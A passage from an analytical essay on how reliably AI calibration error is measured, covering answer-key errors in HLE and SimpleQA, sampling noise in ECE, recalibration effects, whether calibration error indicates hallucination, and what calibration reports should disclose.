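For every model, the drop in calibration error is within about 1.5 points of the gain in accuracy. The two are so close because the models are overconfident almost everywhere, which makes their calibration error close to mean confidence minus accuracy. Mean confidence on the full set hardly changed, so each extra point of accuracy removes about one point of calibration error. This could happen without any improvement in the models' ability to judge their own answers.

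The revision therefore removed between an eighth and a fifth of the measured error. GPT-5.2 still has an error of 36 points. The only change in the models' order was that DeepSeek-V3.2, which had been level with Gemini 3 Pro, moved 3 points ahead of it and drew level with Claude Opus 4.5.

On the revised items alone, the revisions raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 14.4% to 52.5% and cut its calibration error from 63 to 28. This comparison includes only items whose question or answer changed, since changing the worked solution doesn't affect the score. Comparing these gains with those on the full set implies that these items make up about a quarter of it.

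The whole drop can't be attributed to bad labels, because the experts rewrote questions as well as answer keys, and clarifying a question changes the test. On items whose wording had been faulty, the models' mean confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after the correction.

The revision's use of models is a bigger concern. The repair prompt gave a model the earlier responses of other models and asked for the correct answer. Experts made the final decision, but they may have been drawn towards answers that models tend to give. Models' failures could also prompt a second look at an item. A wrong key that most models match would be less likely to be rechecked, so the procedure is better at finding strict errors than lenient ones. Both effects would make the models look better calibrated than they are.

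After revision, every model did at least slightly better on the revised items than on the rest, which fits this worry. Grok 4.1 got 43% of the revised items right but only about 24% of the rest, assuming a quarter of the set was revised. However, many of the revised items may have been fairly easy questions that passed the difficulty filter only because their answer keys were wrong. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

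Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking ranked sixth of the seven models both before and after the revision. The accuracy gains in the paper's text differ from those in its table by up to 0.7 points on the full set, so the last digit of these figures is unreliable.

### SimpleQA's calibration plots

SimpleQA, from 2024, has a much cleaner answer key than HLE. Two people answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept it only if their answers agreed. They then had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong, and a manual check sorted them as follows:

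- In 15 cases the answer was right and the grader had made a mistake.
- In 13 cases the third person had answered incompletely or misread a source.
- In the remaining 28 cases the question or its reference answer was at fault.

Wei and colleagues put the benchmark's own error rate at about 3%. By the same figures, the grader rejected 15 of about 959 answers that should have passed, or roughly 1.6%. In a separate check of 300 graded responses, the researchers disagreed with the grader twice.

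At these rates, a model that gets around 43% of SimpleQA right, as o1-preview did, would lose roughly 2 percentage points of measured accuracy. That is far too little to explain why all the models' results for stated confidence lay well below the diagonal of the calibration plot, so the finding of general overconfidence still holds.

The more favourable result, that o1-preview's answer frequency roughly matched its accuracy, needs more caution. The plot divides 4,326 questions into 30 equal-mass bins of about 144, so each bin's accuracy has a standard error of up to 4 percentage points. Wei and colleagues also grouped the 100 sampled answers to each question by matching strings, so the same date in two formats counts as two answers, each with a lower frequency. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates. This splitting lowers measured confidence without affecting accuracy much, so it could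 make an overconfident model look calibrated. How often it happened is unknown, and a model given the same prompt 100 times may well keep to one format.

Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, partly to deal with incorrect labels. They also removed duplicates and rebalanced the topics, so comparing a model's calibration error on the two versions wouldn't show how much the incorrect labels had distorted the original figure.

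### Which claims survive

When HLE first appeared, the models tested on it were so miscalibrated that no plausible correction of the answer key could make them calibrated. Every model had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80 points. Experts disputed 15.4% of the answers in the key. Even if every disputed answer had caused a correct response to be marked wrong, and these mistakes were spread evenly over the bins, the bound on label errors implies that the calibration error would still be above 64 points. Using FutureHouse's 29% for the whole benchmark would leave it above 50 points.

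The same is true of large differences between models. On the leaderboard in late 2026, two models had measured accuracies of 46.50% and 46.44% but calibration errors of 20 and 51. Since the accuracies nearly match, most of the difference has to come from the second model's much higher confidences, which don't depend on the answer key.

However, the lower of those errors is no longer much larger than the noise. In HLE-Verified's tests, correcting the answer key reduced calibration error by 7 to 10 points, so mistakes in the key could account for perhaps half of a 20-point error.

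Large improvements in calibration error over time are real too, but they may not mean that models have become less confident. The leaderboard's most accurate model scores 54.80% with a calibration error of 39, while the least accurate scores 2.72% with an error of 89. Adding accuracy and calibration error gives a rough upper limit on mean confidence of 94 for the first model and 92 for the second. The stronger model may be just as confident as the weaker one and look better calibrated only because it is right more often.

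Sampling error alone makes small differences in calibration error between models doubtful. On the leaderboard, accuracies near 40% have a margin of error of about 2 points either way, and the calibration error of a uniformly overconfident model has a similar margin. Calibration errors of 49, 50 and 51 are therefore practically indistinguishable.

Wrong answer keys add less uncertainty to comparisons between models than the worst-case bound suggests, because all the models are scored against the same key. The calibration error of the seven models fell by 7 to 10 points between the original and corrected versions of HLE, so the difference between any two models changed by at most about 3 points. On a benchmark like HLE, label errors could easily account for a difference of 2 or 3 points, but are very unlikely to account for one of 10.

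The wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's measured calibration. Han and colleagues tested o3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It got 96.7% right but had a calibration error of 24 because it was often underconfident. When they asked it to explain its confidence as well as its answer, the error fell to 9, even though o3 never gave the explanations. A published ranking may therefore depend on small differences in the prompt.

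A low calibration error can also come from confidences that carry no information. On HLE, o3's stated confidences were spread almost evenly from 0 to 100, and Han and colleagues saw no strong relationship between them and accuracy. Its calibration error of 34 was much lower than o4-mini's 57, but hardly lower than the 36 that random confidences would have produced.

Label noise and small samples do the most damage to claims of near-zero calibration error. With 50 answers per bin and 80% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model shows an average gap of about 4.5 points between confidence and measured accuracy, so a measured ECE of 4 or 5 may be entirely noise. GSM8K has enough questions to keep sampling noise small, but wrong labels can still distort the result. On that dataset, o1 had a mean confidence of 100%, an accuracy of 96.4% and a calibration error of 4 points. Han and colleagues say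 that some of the remaining mistakes on GSM8K are errors in the labels or by the judge. If all of them were, o1 would be perfectly calibrated there, and if none were, it would be overconfident by 4 points.

A near-zero figure can also be too low, because a lenient grader hides overconfidence.

A recalibration method can greatly reduce ECE on HLE while barely improving how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Wizwand's *Confidence Calibration on HLE (test)*, a page that collects published results, lists an ECE of 0.656 for stated confidence and 0.031 for a method called HTC, but AUROC rises only from 0.614 to 0.644. HTC's Brier score is 0.09. Giving every answer a confidence of 10% would produce the same score if the model's accuracy were 10%. A developer who knew the model's approximate accuracy could have matched most of the improvement by giving every answer that number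 as its confidence.

If the labels used to fit the recalibration method come from the same faulty key as the test labels, the final measured error is also too low. For example, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 33.4% under HLE's original key and 43.3% after revision. Giving every answer a confidence of 33.4% would reduce the measured error to zero on the original key but leave the model underconfident by about 10 points on the revised benchmark. That is still much better than the error of 36 from its stated confidences, but it isn't near-perfect calibration. Testing on new questions wouldn't expose the problem unless those questions had a better key.

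### Calibration error is not a measure of hallucination

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) disputes the leaderboard page's claim that high calibration error combined with low accuracy is strong evidence of hallucination in the first models tested. The paper argues that calibration error does not measure hallucination, which it defines as producing plausible falsehoods. It gives two counterexamples, both models that always report 0% confidence. One always answers wrongly, so it hallucinates constantly but has a calibration error of zero. The other always answers correctly, so it never hallucinates but has a calibration error of 100%.

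The objection is correct that ECE can improve without the answers improving. For example, HTC lowers ECE from 0.656 to 0.031 by changing only the confidences, leaving every false answer in place.

This objection has less force against the leaderboard's original conclusion, which also used accuracy. A model with 8% accuracy can't be underconfident by more than 8 points on average, so a calibration error above 80 can only come from wrong answers given with high confidence. Those are hallucinations by most definitions, including Kalai and colleagues'. But this argument weakens as accuracy rises, and it doesn't support using calibration error alone to compare how often models hallucinate.

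HLE also shows little about whether a model would make false statements in ordinary use. Models are prompted to answer every question and get no credit for admitting that they don't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring, which most benchmarks use, trains models to guess. A system that hides its low-confidence answers could give users few falsehoods even if the underlying model produces many. Measuring how often users receive falsehoods requires counting the false answers they see, alongside the questions the system declines.

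Kalai and colleagues also prove that a well-calibrated model can still produce falsehoods. Their result applies to models that have only learned to predict text, and it uses a different definition of calibration, based on the probabilities a model assigns to whole responses. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern that would let the model work out a date it has barely seen, even if its overall probabilities are accurate.

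### What a report of calibration should disclose

Some recent papers report a check of their labels. *BaseCal* (2026), which proposes a recalibration method, used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the judge, compared 100 of its verdicts with human ones, and found one disagreement. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could still be nearly 5%, which could shift ECE by 5 points. To show that fewer than 1% of labels are wrong, researchers would need to check about 300 and find no mistakes.

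*MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own abilities, reports an audit of 420 items separately for six experiments. One of its authors did the audit with the automated scores hidden. In two experiments, the auditor agreed with the automated scores on all 25 items checked, but samples that small are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 11%. In another, the auditor disagreed with 35 of 220 automated scores. *MIRROR* attributes all 35 to software that failed to extract the model's response, and so counts no genuine labelling errors. That distinction doesn't help when measuring calibration, because a misread response produces a wrong label just as a faulty answer key does.

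A reader can judge a calibration figure if the report includes:

- **The confidence method.** This means the exact prompt or formula, the number of responses with no stated confidence, and what happened to them and to refusals.
- **Accuracy and mean confidence.** They cost nothing to report, and they are enough to catch an impossible figure like those in the HLE results.
- **The calculation.** Readers need to know whether the gaps are absolute or squared, how the bins were set, how ties were broken, and which version of the code produced the figure. Zhai and colleagues describe HLE's setting of 100 as a smoothing parameter, when it is the target number of answers per bin.
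- **The grader and the answer key.** Judge models and keys both change. The Center for AI Safety, one of HLE's two organisers, now maintains HLE-Rolling, which corrects faulty questions and also replaces some easy ones with harder ones. Its September 2026 version will give different calibration errors from the original for both reasons.
- **An audit of the labels.** It should give sensitivity and specificity separately, at low and high confidence, with the number of answers checked. It should count extraction failures as errors and state whether the auditors checked facts or only compared answers with the key.
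- **The uncertainty.** An interval for the error is best. The average error that a perfectly calibrated model would show on the same confidences is the minimum, because it tells readers how low the figure could have gone.
- **A ranking measure and a simple baseline.** AUROC and the error of a constant confidence together show whether a low ECE reflects any knowledge of which answers are right.
- **The labels behind any recalibration.** If the same key supplied the labels for fitting and testing, a sample of human-checked answers should supply a second test.
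- **The data.** A file with the confidence, the label and the response for each question lets other people redo the calculation when someone corrects the key.
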